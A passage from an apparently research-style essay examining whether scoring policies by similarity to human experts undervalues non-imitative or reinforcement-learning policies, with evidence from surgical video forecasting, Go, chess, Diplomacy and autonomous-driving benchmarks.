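If the RL policies were following other sound plans, they should diverge from the surgeon's actions gradually, because one second is hardly enough time for a different plan. The surgeon is usually still doing the same thing one second later, which is probably why DARIL's score drops only from 34.6% for the current frame to 33.6% for the next.

Most of the gap between the RL methods and DARIL is already present one second ahead. World-model RL trails DARIL by 19.6 points at one second and 26.1 at ten, and direct video RL trails it by 11.0 and 13.3. Both methods recognise the current action about as well as DARIL does, so they would probably have scored close to 33% at one second if they had repeated their prediction for the current frame.

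A policy could lose that many points through valid alternatives only if it kept proposing that the surgeon switch to another equally good action within the next second. This is implausible in an operation where a single action, such as holding the gallbladder taut, can last for minutes. A baseline that always predicts that the current action will continue would show how much forecasting each method, including DARIL, did, but Boels and colleagues did not test one.

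### How close 3.1% is to guessing

The world-model policy's score at ten seconds is close to what random guesses would get. For a classifier that guesses at random, the area under the precision-recall curve equals the share of positive cases, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains. With 161,005 labels, 100,863 frames and 100 classes, the average share is

$$\frac{161{,}005}{100{,}863 \times 100} \approx 1.6\%$$

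Nwoye and Padoy give a slightly lower count of 151,000 labels, which makes the figure 1.5%. Guessing by class frequency does no better. A model that always gives gallbladder retraction a confidence of 48%, because it occurs in 48% of frames, can't distinguish one frame from another.

The practical floor may be somewhat higher, because the standard score averages over videos, and an action is more frequent in the videos where it occurs than in the dataset as a whole. Jiang and colleagues tested three general-purpose models that never got a complete triplet right on CholecT50, and each scored an mAP of 2.35%. They may not have tested on the same ten videos, but the figure suggests that 3.1% is less than one percentage point above the score of a model with no usable knowledge of the task.

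A competent policy with unusual habits should do better than that, because anatomy and the order of the operation constrain every surgeon. Surgeons have to expose the cystic duct before they clip it, and clip it before they cut it. A policy that followed this order would tend to predict clipping at roughly the same times as the surgeon did it, and its average precision for clipping would be well above chance.

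The mAP score could still hide some skill. A policy that predicted the two most common actions perfectly and guessed at the other 98 would have an mAP of about 2.8%, even though those two actions make up 48% of all labels. Training on cosine similarity encourages this kind of specialisation. Average precision for each class would show whether the world-model policy had specialised in this way, but the paper breaks down only DARIL's results, and only by instrument, verb and target. Either way, the score is no evidence of a good alternative way to operate.

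### Sparse rewards, poor states and overfitting

Boels and colleagues also list faults in their own RL methods, including sparse reward, and these explain the results more easily. DARIL's network learns from its loss which of the 100 classes were present in each frame, while an RL policy learns from its reward only how good its own prediction was. A class picked at random is present in a random frame 1.6% of the time, so a policy that explores by guessing rarely earns a reward and learns little from each guess.

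Training on recordings makes this worse because, in direct video RL, the next frame is the same whatever the policy predicts. Reinforcement learning is useful mainly because it can account for the consequences of actions, but here the predicted actions don't affect what happens next. It becomes a noisier way of fitting the labels that DARIL learns from directly.

The world model responds to the policy's actions, but it was trained on videos that show only what followed the surgeon's own choices. When the policy chooses a different action, the model has to extrapolate, and each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Accumulated extrapolation errors would account for the fall from 14.0% at one second to 3.1% at ten.

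Poor state representation, another fault on the list, is a weaker explanation by itself. DARIL also uses frame embeddings, so they would have to harm RL more than imitation. Overfitting is a weaker explanation for the same reason. Forty operations are few, and Boels and colleagues think their models probably overfit, but they don't single out the RL ones. Scores on the training videos would show whether the RL policies had memorised more than DARIL or had never learned to predict the surgeon.

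A model trained with a reward for matching labels can still perform well on this dataset. Jiang and colleagues used such a reward in the third of four training stages, after two stages of supervised learning, and their finished model recognised triplets far more accurately than the other vision-language models they tested. They trained it to recognise current actions, which is easier than forecasting, and the comparison doesn't isolate what the RL stage contributed. Still, their result makes it more likely that the poor results of Boels and colleagues came from their particular set-up than from RL in general.

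### Asking surgeons about the mismatches

Nobody has checked whether the predictions the test rejected were surgically sound. Surgeons could do this by watching a clip that stops at the moment of prediction and judging whether a proposed next action would be acceptable, without knowing where the proposal came from. The proposals would include mismatches from DARIL and each RL policy, the action the surgeon actually took, and some random actions. The last two groups are controls. If raters accepted most of the random actions, their approval of the others would mean little.

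If the bias claim is correct, surgeons would accept a larger share of the RL policies' mismatches than of DARIL's, and the gap would be large enough to offset the difference in matches. Suppose that DARIL's first choice matched the surgeon's action 50% of the time and an RL policy's matched it 30% of the time. If surgeons accepted a fifth of DARIL's mismatches, 60% of its predictions would be acceptable. For the RL policy to reach 60%, surgeons would have to accept 30 of its 70 mismatches in every 100 predictions, or about 43%.

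*Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports a similar exercise, in which trainees and consultants in the UK and Ireland looked for errors in videos from Cholec80, the source of 45 of CholecT50's 50 operations. The participants first studied definitions and video examples of each type of error. Applying the same method to the CholecT50 recordings would also test the assumption that the demonstrations are near-optimal.

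It is unclear how varied those demonstrations are, because sources disagree on how many surgeons performed the 80 operations. The error study gives the number as 80, while *Artificial intelligence-assisted phase recognition and skill assessment in laparoscopic surgery*, a systematic review, gives it as 13. More surgeons would probably mean more varied habits, and so more cases where a sound prediction fails to match.

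*Cholec80-CVS* would allow a partial check without new raters. It assesses the Cholec80 videos for the critical view of safety, which sets three conditions for clipping and cutting. Only two structures may be visibly connected to the gallbladder, its lower third must be separated from the liver, and the triangle of tissue around the duct and artery must be clear. If an RL policy predicted clipping of the cystic duct before the surgeon had met these conditions, the prediction was probably wrong. If it predicted clipping afterwards, while the surgeon was still tidying the area, the prediction may have been reasonable.

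Other work on surgical planning allows for some alternatives. *SAP-Bench* (2025) reports both strict and relaxed accuracy. The relaxed measure also accepts the action that the surgeon took one step later, on the grounds that surgeons can safely reorder certain steps. *Surgical Action Planning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses strict and relaxed scores on 225 samples from CholecT50. Such a rule allows for differences in timing, but a policy that would use another instrument still gets no credit unless the surgeon uses that instrument next.

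In an example from *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026), an AI system predicts clipping as the most likely next step when the cystic duct and artery are exposed. Its second prediction is aspiration, to keep the view clear during clipping. Both seem sensible, though that judgement comes from the system itself. *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (2026) proposes a different standard, adherence to surgical protocol, which would not require a prediction to match the recording.

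### Tests on tissue and in simulators

Even a panel of surgeons could judge only whether an action looked reasonable, because recorded video cannot show what would have happened if the surgeon had taken it. Boels and colleagues name their lack of data on patient outcomes as a limitation and suggest that scores based on those outcomes might favour RL.

Several groups now test policies, mostly ones trained by imitation learning, by carrying out their actions and counting successes. Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, trained policies from demonstrations on the da Vinci surgical robot. The robot measures its own joints imprecisely, and policies trained on positions calculated from those measurements often failed. Training succeeded when they described each action as a relative movement instead. A score based on similarity to the recorded positions could easily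 have missed the problem, because those positions were unreliable.

Results also depend on where the test takes place. In *SurgVIL* (2026), two imitation policies each completed a needle task in 19 of 20 trials on a suture pad. On porcine liver and gallbladder tissue, one succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the other in none. The task on the pad was too easy to reveal this difference, and a similarity score computed on demonstrations from the pad might well have failed to reveal it too.

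These trials compare imitation policies with one another. *SurgicAI*, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, provides a simulated suturing platform on which researchers can train and test both imitation and RL policies. Boels and colleagues cite earlier work in which RL policies learned to steer instruments through blood vessels to remove clots, with high success rates. Those policies could try an action and see the result, which none of the policies trained on CholecT50 could do.

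## Board games: predicting human moves, winning, and playing alongside people

A game of Go has a clear winner, and programs can easily play each other thousands of times. Researchers can therefore measure both how often a policy matches expert moves and how well it plays, which was impossible with recorded surgery. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the policy that matched expert moves more often played worse.

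### One Go network, trained in two ways

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and used no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. To choose a move in self-play, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a set of 1,600 simulated continuations that the network guides towards promising moves. The share of simulations that pass through each move gives new probabilities π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. Training then adjusts the network to reproduce π and to predict the actual result z. Apart from a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss is:

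$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. They used the same loss but set π to 1 for the move the human played and 0 for every other move, which turns the second term into the behaviour-cloning loss. They also gave the term for the result less weight. In a sense, both networks learned by imitation, one from human players and the other from its own search.

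They then tested both on a separate collection of professional games, and later added a larger self-taught network:

| Network | Match with professional moves | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught player beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The human-trained network had the higher match rate, so choosing between the two by that measure would have meant picking the much weaker player.

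The 5.3-point gap in match rate is smaller than the effect of changing the experts. The human-trained network matched 60.4% of moves in new amateur games from KGS, but its match rate was 6.1 points lower on professional games. The larger self-taught network matched professionals more often than the smaller one, although it was further above human strength.

Match rate and strength also rose together among networks that learned only from people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the original AlphaGo paper, compared human-trained networks of three sizes by playing each against the middle one without search. The smallest matched 54.6% of human moves and won 36% of its games, while the largest matched 55.9% and won 67%. With the training method held fixed, a 1.3-point higher match rate therefore went with a large gain in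 strength, but between training methods the network with the higher match rate was weaker, even though the gap in match rate was four times as large. This is the pattern to expect if the score is biased against reinforcement learning rather than merely noisy.

The cause of the mismatches is less clear. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known, and Silver and colleagues suggest that its strategy may be qualitatively different from human play. But they did not classify the mismatched moves as better than, worse than, or as good as the professional's. The expert ceiling must account for some of the mismatches, because AlphaGo Zero plays better than the professionals.

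### Playing strength with and without search

The experiment has a confound, because Silver and colleagues measured the match rate on the network's most probable move, without search, but measured playing strength with search. Both players searched, so the contest between them was fair. But the search uses the network's estimate of who is winning as well as its move probabilities, and the self-taught network's estimate had the lower error. (One sentence in the text gives this advantage to the human-trained network, but the table of errors shows the opposite.) The self-taught player may have won partly because it evaluated positions more accurately, which a match rate does not measure.

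This effect was large in another experiment in the same paper, in which Silver and colleagues merged two networks, one for choosing moves and one for evaluating positions. The merged network predicted professional moves slightly less accurately, but its playing strength with search was about 600 Elo points higher, enough to win about 97% of games against the version with separate networks.

Without search, the larger self-taught network reached 3,055 Elo, only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, using search on 176 graphics processors. The human-trained network in the 2016 paper scored 1,517 without search, on a scale tied to the same older programs. The later network was much bigger and better designed, so self-play can't explain the whole difference of about 1,500 points.

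The 2016 paper contains a better-controlled comparison. Silver and colleagues first trained a network to predict human moves, then copied its weights into a second network and trained that one further with policy gradient reinforcement learning. The second network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After one day, it won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from. Without using any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

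Since the two networks had the same design and the same starting weights, the extra training must explain the result. However, the RL network drew its moves at random from its output probabilities. If the human-trained network did the same, it would sometimes have played a poor move that only a few people choose, and always playing its most probable move might have closed some of the gap. The paper gives no match rate for the RL network. That rate probably fell, because the starting weights came from training to make human moves as probable as possible, but this experiment alone can't confirm a reversal.

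### A human-like network as a guide for search

When Silver and colleagues put the two 2016 networks into AlphaGo's search, the human-trained one worked better, even though it was the weaker player on its own. The search favours moves with a high estimated value plus a bonus for exploration:

$$u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

P is the probability the network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose that one network gives three candidate moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Before the search has tried the third move, its bonus is 20 times larger with the first network. If that move is the best, the search could take a long time to find it with the second network.

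Silver and colleagues presumed, but did not test, that the human-trained network helped because people "select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. For judging positions, however, a value network trained on the RL policy's games worked better than one based on the human-trained policy. AlphaGo therefore used the human-trained network to suggest moves and the RL-derived value network to evaluate them.

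Human data turned out to be unnecessary for this purpose. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used hand-made features of the board. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11.

### Maia and the prediction of human chess moves

Chess programs have been far stronger than people for years, which makes them dull opponents and often poor teachers. The usual remedy is to make a program search fewer moves ahead. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether this makes it play like a weaker person. They collected games from the website Lichess in nine rating bands, with about 500,000 positions in each, and measured how often various programs chose the human's move.

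Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on its search depth and the players' rating. The deepest version was among the best predictors even for weak players, so limiting the depth weakened the engine without making its play more human. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained by self-play like AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained nine networks of a similar design, called Maia, on 12 million human games each. Their best result was 52.9%, and each network was most accurate for players rated near those whose games it was trained on.

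Leela and Stockfish play far better than any version of Maia, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia to predict human moves, so a correct prediction matches the person's move even when that move is a blunder. This ability could make a program a more natural opponent or help it warn a student about a likely mistake.

The chess data also allow a partial test of whether reinforcement learners score lower because they choose good moves that the human didn't play. McIlroy-Young and colleagues sorted positions by how much better the player's chances were after the best move than after the second-best, according to Stockfish. As expected, every model matched people's moves less often when the two moves were about equally good. But Maia's lead over Leela stayed roughly constant. If Leela had trailed mainly because it chose other good moves, the gap should have narrowed in positions where one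 move was clearly best.

Human mistakes are a more likely source of much of Maia's lead over Leela. Maia predicted moves better at almost every level of move quality, including large blunders. Most of these players were amateurs, who err often, and a strong engine can match an error only by playing badly. Mistakes may explain a different share of such a lead when the humans are professionals or surgeons.

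Maia's high match rate also did not mean that it played at the same level as the people it copied. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their level, except in very fast games. The weakest versions seem to play better than the players they copy, probably because choosing the most common move averages out individual errors. Stronger players plan further ahead, and the moves they find this way are harder to copy for a network that only recognises typical moves.

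### Search that improves both scores

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that adding a short tree search to Maia lowered its match rate by 5 to 10 points. Jacob and colleagues got the opposite result by changing a constant, written c_puct, that determines how closely the search follows the human-trained network. They used 50 simulations per move and also ran the test in Go, with a network trained on professional games:

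| Human-trained network | No search | Search, c_puct = 2 | Search, c_puct = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1900 (chess) | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Professional games (Go) | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a moderate setting, the search made the policy both stronger and more human-like. The policy won more than 90% of games against the original network under some settings and also predicted human moves better than that network did. When the search relied too little on the human-trained network, the policy matched human moves less often than the original network.

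Better play therefore does not always reduce similarity to experts, because a clone that plays worse than the experts it imitates can become more like them by improving. This also makes the confound in the AlphaGo Zero experiment harder to resolve, since search might have raised or lowered the program's similarity to professionals.

### Newer models and the limit on prediction

Human move prediction has continued to improve. On a common set of 884,049 chess positions, Monroe and colleagues report accuracies of 51.6% for Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2, 55.9% for Allie, the model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, and 57.1% for their own Maia-3, released in May 2026. In November 2026, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* reported a model that also uses the players' clocks. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall on a newer set of games and by 4.92 points when players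 were nearly out of time. Scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. The clock helps predict what a hurried person will play, even though it has no bearing on which move is best on the board.

No model will come close to matching 100% of human moves, because even the same amateur does not always make the same choice in the same position (*Learning to Imitate with Less*, 2025). *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) also criticises move accuracy for failing to capture the natural variability of human decisions. Top-1 match is thus an imperfect measure even of resemblance, since a program can maximise it by always playing the most common human move.

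Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and strong performance need not conflict. They trained a second network with Maia-3's design on games that Leela had played against itself, and this network added over 100 Elo points to Leela and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The result shows that one design can serve either goal when trained on different data, whereas the searches of Jacob and colleagues improved both human compatibility and strength in a single player. *Matilda* (2026) also combines the two through search, using Maia-3 to guide an engine in chess and a human-imitation network from the program KataGo in Go.

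### Diplomacy and the need for shared conventions

Go and chess are two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A balanced game of this kind has a *minimax* strategy, which does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play can approach this strategy without any knowledge of human habits. The guarantee does not hold when there are more players or when their interests partly overlap.

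Diplomacy is a game of this harder kind. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they all write their orders for each turn at the same time. A unit can attack or support another player's attack, but the support counts only if its order names the exact move that player makes. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk, so they have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

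Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules, DORA averaged 87% of the available score over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where equal players would average 14.3%, one DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs.

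DORA had evidently learned a consistent way to play that worked well among its own copies. Its conventions differed from human ones, but it also did poorly with a version of itself that Bakhtin and colleagues trained from a different random start. The two versions scored just 3.2% and 7.5% when each played among six copies of the other. If two allies can attack from either side, for instance, both plans may work equally well, but a player who supports the plan its ally didn't choose wastes the move.

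A third program began self-play from networks trained on human games and kept the human-trained network to suggest moves. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots. Jacob and colleagues later found that this program matched human orders 37.8% of the time, and DORA 29.1%. The match score and the results among human-like players ranked these two programs in the same order.

### A penalty for leaving human play

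Jacob and colleagues built this dependence on human habits into the objective. Their method, piKL, maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from τ, a policy cloned from human games:

$$\tilde u(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour is fixed and action a has expected reward Q(a), the best policy is proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), so it departs far from the clone only when another action's advantage is large relative to λ. Suppose the clone gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the less common one has an expected reward 0.1 higher. The policy chooses the better action 22% of the time with λ = 1, 40% with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01.

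With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much in games with six clones. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders better and scored higher than searches with no penalty. Some similarity to human play therefore improved results, but full imitation did not. In a pool of eight different programs, the clone's average score was 7.9%, compared with 32.9% for the version with the weak penalty.

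Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added the penalty to self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, models other players as following human habits to varying degrees but applies only a weak penalty to its own moves. They entered two versions of it and two older types of agent in a tournament of 200 games against 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who did not know which player was the program.

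| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker minimum penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | RL against clones of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The ranks include only the 43 participants who played at least five games. Each program played only 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or even than BRBot. DORA's poor result is much clearer. Three expert players also judged the moves without knowing which agent had made them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

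BRBot's score of 23% complicates the case for similarity. BRBot was not penalized in training for moves that differed from human play, but all its opponents were clones, so it learned what works among people. Its score suggests that practice with human-like partners provides much of the benefit, though the penalty seems to add something more. In a larger test among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, while BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of 1 point. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to overfitting, since the clones make bad mistakes that real people seldom make, and an agent trained only against clones learns to rely on those mistakes.

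### When other people's expectations decide the outcome

Whether an unusual action is a valid alternative can depend on what the other players expect. A winning move in Go still wins if nobody has played it before. In Diplomacy, an attack that needs an ally's support fails if the ally expects a different attack, even if the plan would be sound among players who shared it. Departing from convention then makes the action worse, so a match score should count it as an error.

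This justifies similarity to human play only where other players rely on it. A match score also penalises a Diplomacy player for an unusual order that no one else needs to anticipate, and it would place a pure clone at or near the top despite its poor results. Games with real people show directly how much broken conventions hurt results, without penalising harmless differences. They are also slow and expensive, so most of the Diplomacy experiments used programs trained on human games instead of people. A match score is a sensible check on those programs because they are meant to behave as people would.

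Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the conventions that human drivers already use, even if self-play has produced another solution that works among copies of the car. The other drivers need to know who will go first, but most do not care whether the car stops half a metre earlier than a human would.

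## Driving: distance from the human's path against simulated driving

A driving policy usually outputs a path for the next few seconds, and researchers call such a policy a *planner*. As in Go, the same planner can be tested both on how close its path is to a human driver's and on how well it drives in a simulator. In 2023, researchers found that the two tests ranked a group of planners in nearly opposite orders.

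### How nuPlan scores a planner

That comparison used nuPlan, a benchmark described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024). It contains 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore by people who were instructed to drive naturally and safely. The planner receives a detailed map and the positions of other road users, so it does not need to interpret camera images.

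The open-loop score combines average displacement error (ADE), final displacement error and errors in the direction the car points, all measured over up to eight seconds. A plan that strays too far from the human's path scores zero for the whole scenario.

In the closed-loop test, a controller steers a simulated car along the planned path. The score for each scenario is

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{5T + 5P + 4S + 2C}{16}$$

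T measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision, P its progress along the route, S how well it keeps to the speed limit and C its comfort, each from 0 to 1. The multipliers m fall below 1, often to 0, if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives against traffic or makes too little progress. A safe, comfortable and legal drive with a progress score of 0.6 gets 14/16, or about 0.88. A planner that causes a crash with another car usually gets 0. The recording still affects the score slightly, because P compares the car's progress with the human's, but the score doesn't penalize the car for using a different lane from the human.

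The closed-loop test has two versions. In the *non-reactive* version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the *reactive* version, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the vehicle ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

On an empty road, a slow car accelerates at a rate close to a, then accelerates less as its speed v approaches the target v₀. The last term makes it brake when the gap s to the vehicle ahead is smaller than the safety margin s\*. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both versions.

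### Planners in reverse order

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran planners through all three tests. IDM was one of them, since the formula can also drive the tested car along the centre of a lane. They added two planners of their own:

- *PDM-Open* is a small network trained to minimise the distance to the human's path. It receives the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent motion, but no information about other vehicles.
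- *PDM-Closed* learns nothing from demonstrations. It uses IDM to generate 15 candidate paths, from five target speeds and three positions across the lane, simulates four seconds of each and picks the one with the best score.

All scores are out of 100:

| Planner | Method | Closed-loop, reactive | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |
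| IDM | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| Recorded human path | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

The rank correlation between these six planners' reactive and open-loop scores is −0.77, on a scale where 1 means both scores put the planners in the same order and −1 means the orders are opposite. The planner with the highest open-loop score ignores every other vehicle.

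The human path scores 100 in the open-loop test by definition. It scores below 100 in non-reactive traffic partly because the controller sometimes drifts off the path. Its score is lower in reactive traffic probably because the path is fixed, while the other vehicles no longer move as they did in the recording. PDM-Closed's 12-point lead over the recording is therefore not evidence that it drives better than a person.

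One of Dauner and colleagues' examples shows how the ranking of two planners can reverse between open-loop scoring and simulation. IDM chooses a different lane from the human driver's, so its plan lies well to one side of the recorded path and gets a low open-loop score. In simulation, the car stays on the road throughout and gets a high score. PDM-Open chooses the human's lane, so its open-loop score is high. But when it controls the car, it makes small errors and plans its next path from the resulting position, which carries the errors forward until the car eventually leaves the road.

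The open-loop score also affected a public ranking. The 2023 nuPlan challenge averaged it with the scores from the two simulations. IDM scored slightly higher than Urban Driver in both simulations (72 and 75, against 68 and 70) but much lower on the open-loop test (29 against 86), so its overall score was 59 and Urban Driver's was 75.

No planner in the table was trained with reinforcement learning. The original Urban Driver used policy gradients, but Dauner and colleagues trained their version in open loop. The results show that measuring distance from the human's path can undervalue planners that weren't trained to imitate people. It might undervalue a reinforcement learner for the same reason, but comparing rule-based planners with imitation learners cannot establish a bias against reinforcement learning.

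### Penalised alternatives and compounding error

In the lane example, IDM loses open-loop points for choosing a valid lane that the human didn't take, while PDM-Open fails in simulation because its errors compound. Both effects make the tests disagree more, but they need different remedies. Accepting more than one lane as correct would improve IDM's open-loop score but would not reveal PDM-Open's drift.

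A third planner, PDM-Hybrid, scores 84 in open-loop evaluation, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed, even though the two drive identically. The nuPlan controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. PDM-Hybrid keeps those two seconds from PDM-Closed and uses a network to move the later positions closer to where a human would go. The two planners therefore get the same closed-loop scores, and the extra 42 open-loop points come entirely from the part of the plan that the car never follows.

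PDM-Closed's original later positions had no effect on the driving, so they were not necessarily good alternatives to the human's. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose only from 84 to 87, while the reactive score fell from 92 to 58.

IDM gives a clearer example of good driving being penalised. Lowering its acceleration limit from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but cut its reactive score from 77 to 54. IDM does not learn from data, so the version with the higher limit lost similarity points because of a setting that improved its simulated driving, rather than because it had learned poorly.

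The best evidence for compounding error comes from two versions of PDM-Open that lacked the centre line. Giving one of them the car's past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the reactive score from 51 to 38. Both versions were clones of the same drivers, so a preference for other lanes is an unlikely explanation. A network given past motion can learn to continue it, which works well on a recording of a competent human, but in closed loop the past motion includes the network's own mistakes. PlanCNN receives no information about the car's own motion, and Dauner and colleagues suggest that this may be why it drove best among the learned planners.

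These experiments don't show what share of the reversal each cause explains. Researchers could estimate the shares by scoring each plan against the nearest suitable lane, which would remove much of the penalty for alternatives, and by starting the planners slightly off the human's path, which would expose poor recovery.

### Does the simulator favour PDM-Closed?

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that reactive traffic may give IDM an unfair advantage, because the other vehicles follow nearly the same formula as the tested car. That advantage cannot explain the reversal, because in non-reactive traffic, where the other vehicles don't use IDM, PDM-Closed still scored 93 and IDM 76, compared with 50 for PDM-Open.

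The choice of traffic can still change which planner looks best. IDM vehicles respond only to what is ahead of them, so they handle junctions poorly. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with vehicles controlled by a model trained on real traffic. The recorded human path's score then rose from 76 to 94 on randomly chosen scenes, which suggests that unrealistic traffic had lowered it. On a set of hard scenes, PDM-Closed fell from 75 to 67, while PlanTF, an imitative planner, rose from 60 to 73 and overtook it.

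Imitative planners have also improved since 2023. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on planners trained by reinforcement, reports scores of 85 to 90 for them in non-reactive traffic, close to PDM-Closed. Diffusion Planner, one of them, drops from 90 to 83 in IDM traffic. The large lead that rule-based planners had over imitative ones in 2023 therefore depended on the planners and traffic of the time. The open-loop score is still a poor guide to which planner drives better, because PDM-Hybrid could double it without changing how the car drove.

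PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, also benefits from metric alignment. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the score it uses to pick a path closely resembles the one nuPlan uses to grade it. Plain IDM does not choose paths this way, yet it still beat every learned planner in the table. The alignment might explain much of the 15-point gap between IDM and PDM-Closed in reactive traffic, but it does not explain IDM's lead over imitation.

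The closed-loop score also misses some driving skills. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, because attempts to do so often ended in collisions, yet it has the highest score in the table. The simulator also causes problems. If a planner gets ahead of the human's recorded position, objects can appear suddenly in front of the car, and in non-reactive traffic the other vehicles don't respond to it.

### A planner that could not see the road

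Distance has a different weakness on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Researchers commonly used it to test *end-to-end* planners, which work directly from camera images and other sensor data. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, AD-MLP, without images. Its only inputs were the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, plus a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

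AD-MLP's plans were 0.29 metres from the human path on average. VAD-Base, a full end-to-end planner that also received the car's motion, averaged 0.37 metres, and UniAD, another well-known planner, averaged 1.03 metres. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP, their own network, "an impractical toy". Its collision rate was slightly higher than VAD-Base's, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

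Some of its inputs made the task easier than real driving. The recent positions came from a human driver, so they were always sensible. The command came from the future part of the recording. It was "left" if the human moved more than two metres to the left over the next three seconds.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, therefore repeated the experiment without the past positions. The network's average distance was still only 0.35 metres. They found that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing at the current speed is usually a good prediction. A rule that always predicted this averaged 0.83 metres from the human path, closer than a version of UniAD without information about the car's own motion.

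They then counted how often each plan crossed the edge of the road. The own-motion network's plans did so in 2.9% of cases. A version of UniAD that also received the car's motion did so in 1.6%, even though its plans were further from the human path (0.46 metres). In another test, they gave VAD blank camera images. It could no longer detect anything around the car, but its planning score hardly changed.

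AD-MLP scored well because most of the recorded driving was easy to extrapolate, which has little to do with valid alternatives to the human's path. On harder recordings, the network scores poorly on distance too. *iPad* (2025) reports that on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, AD-MLP's plans were 3.64 metres from the expert's over two seconds. When AD-MLP drove the routes, it completed none successfully.

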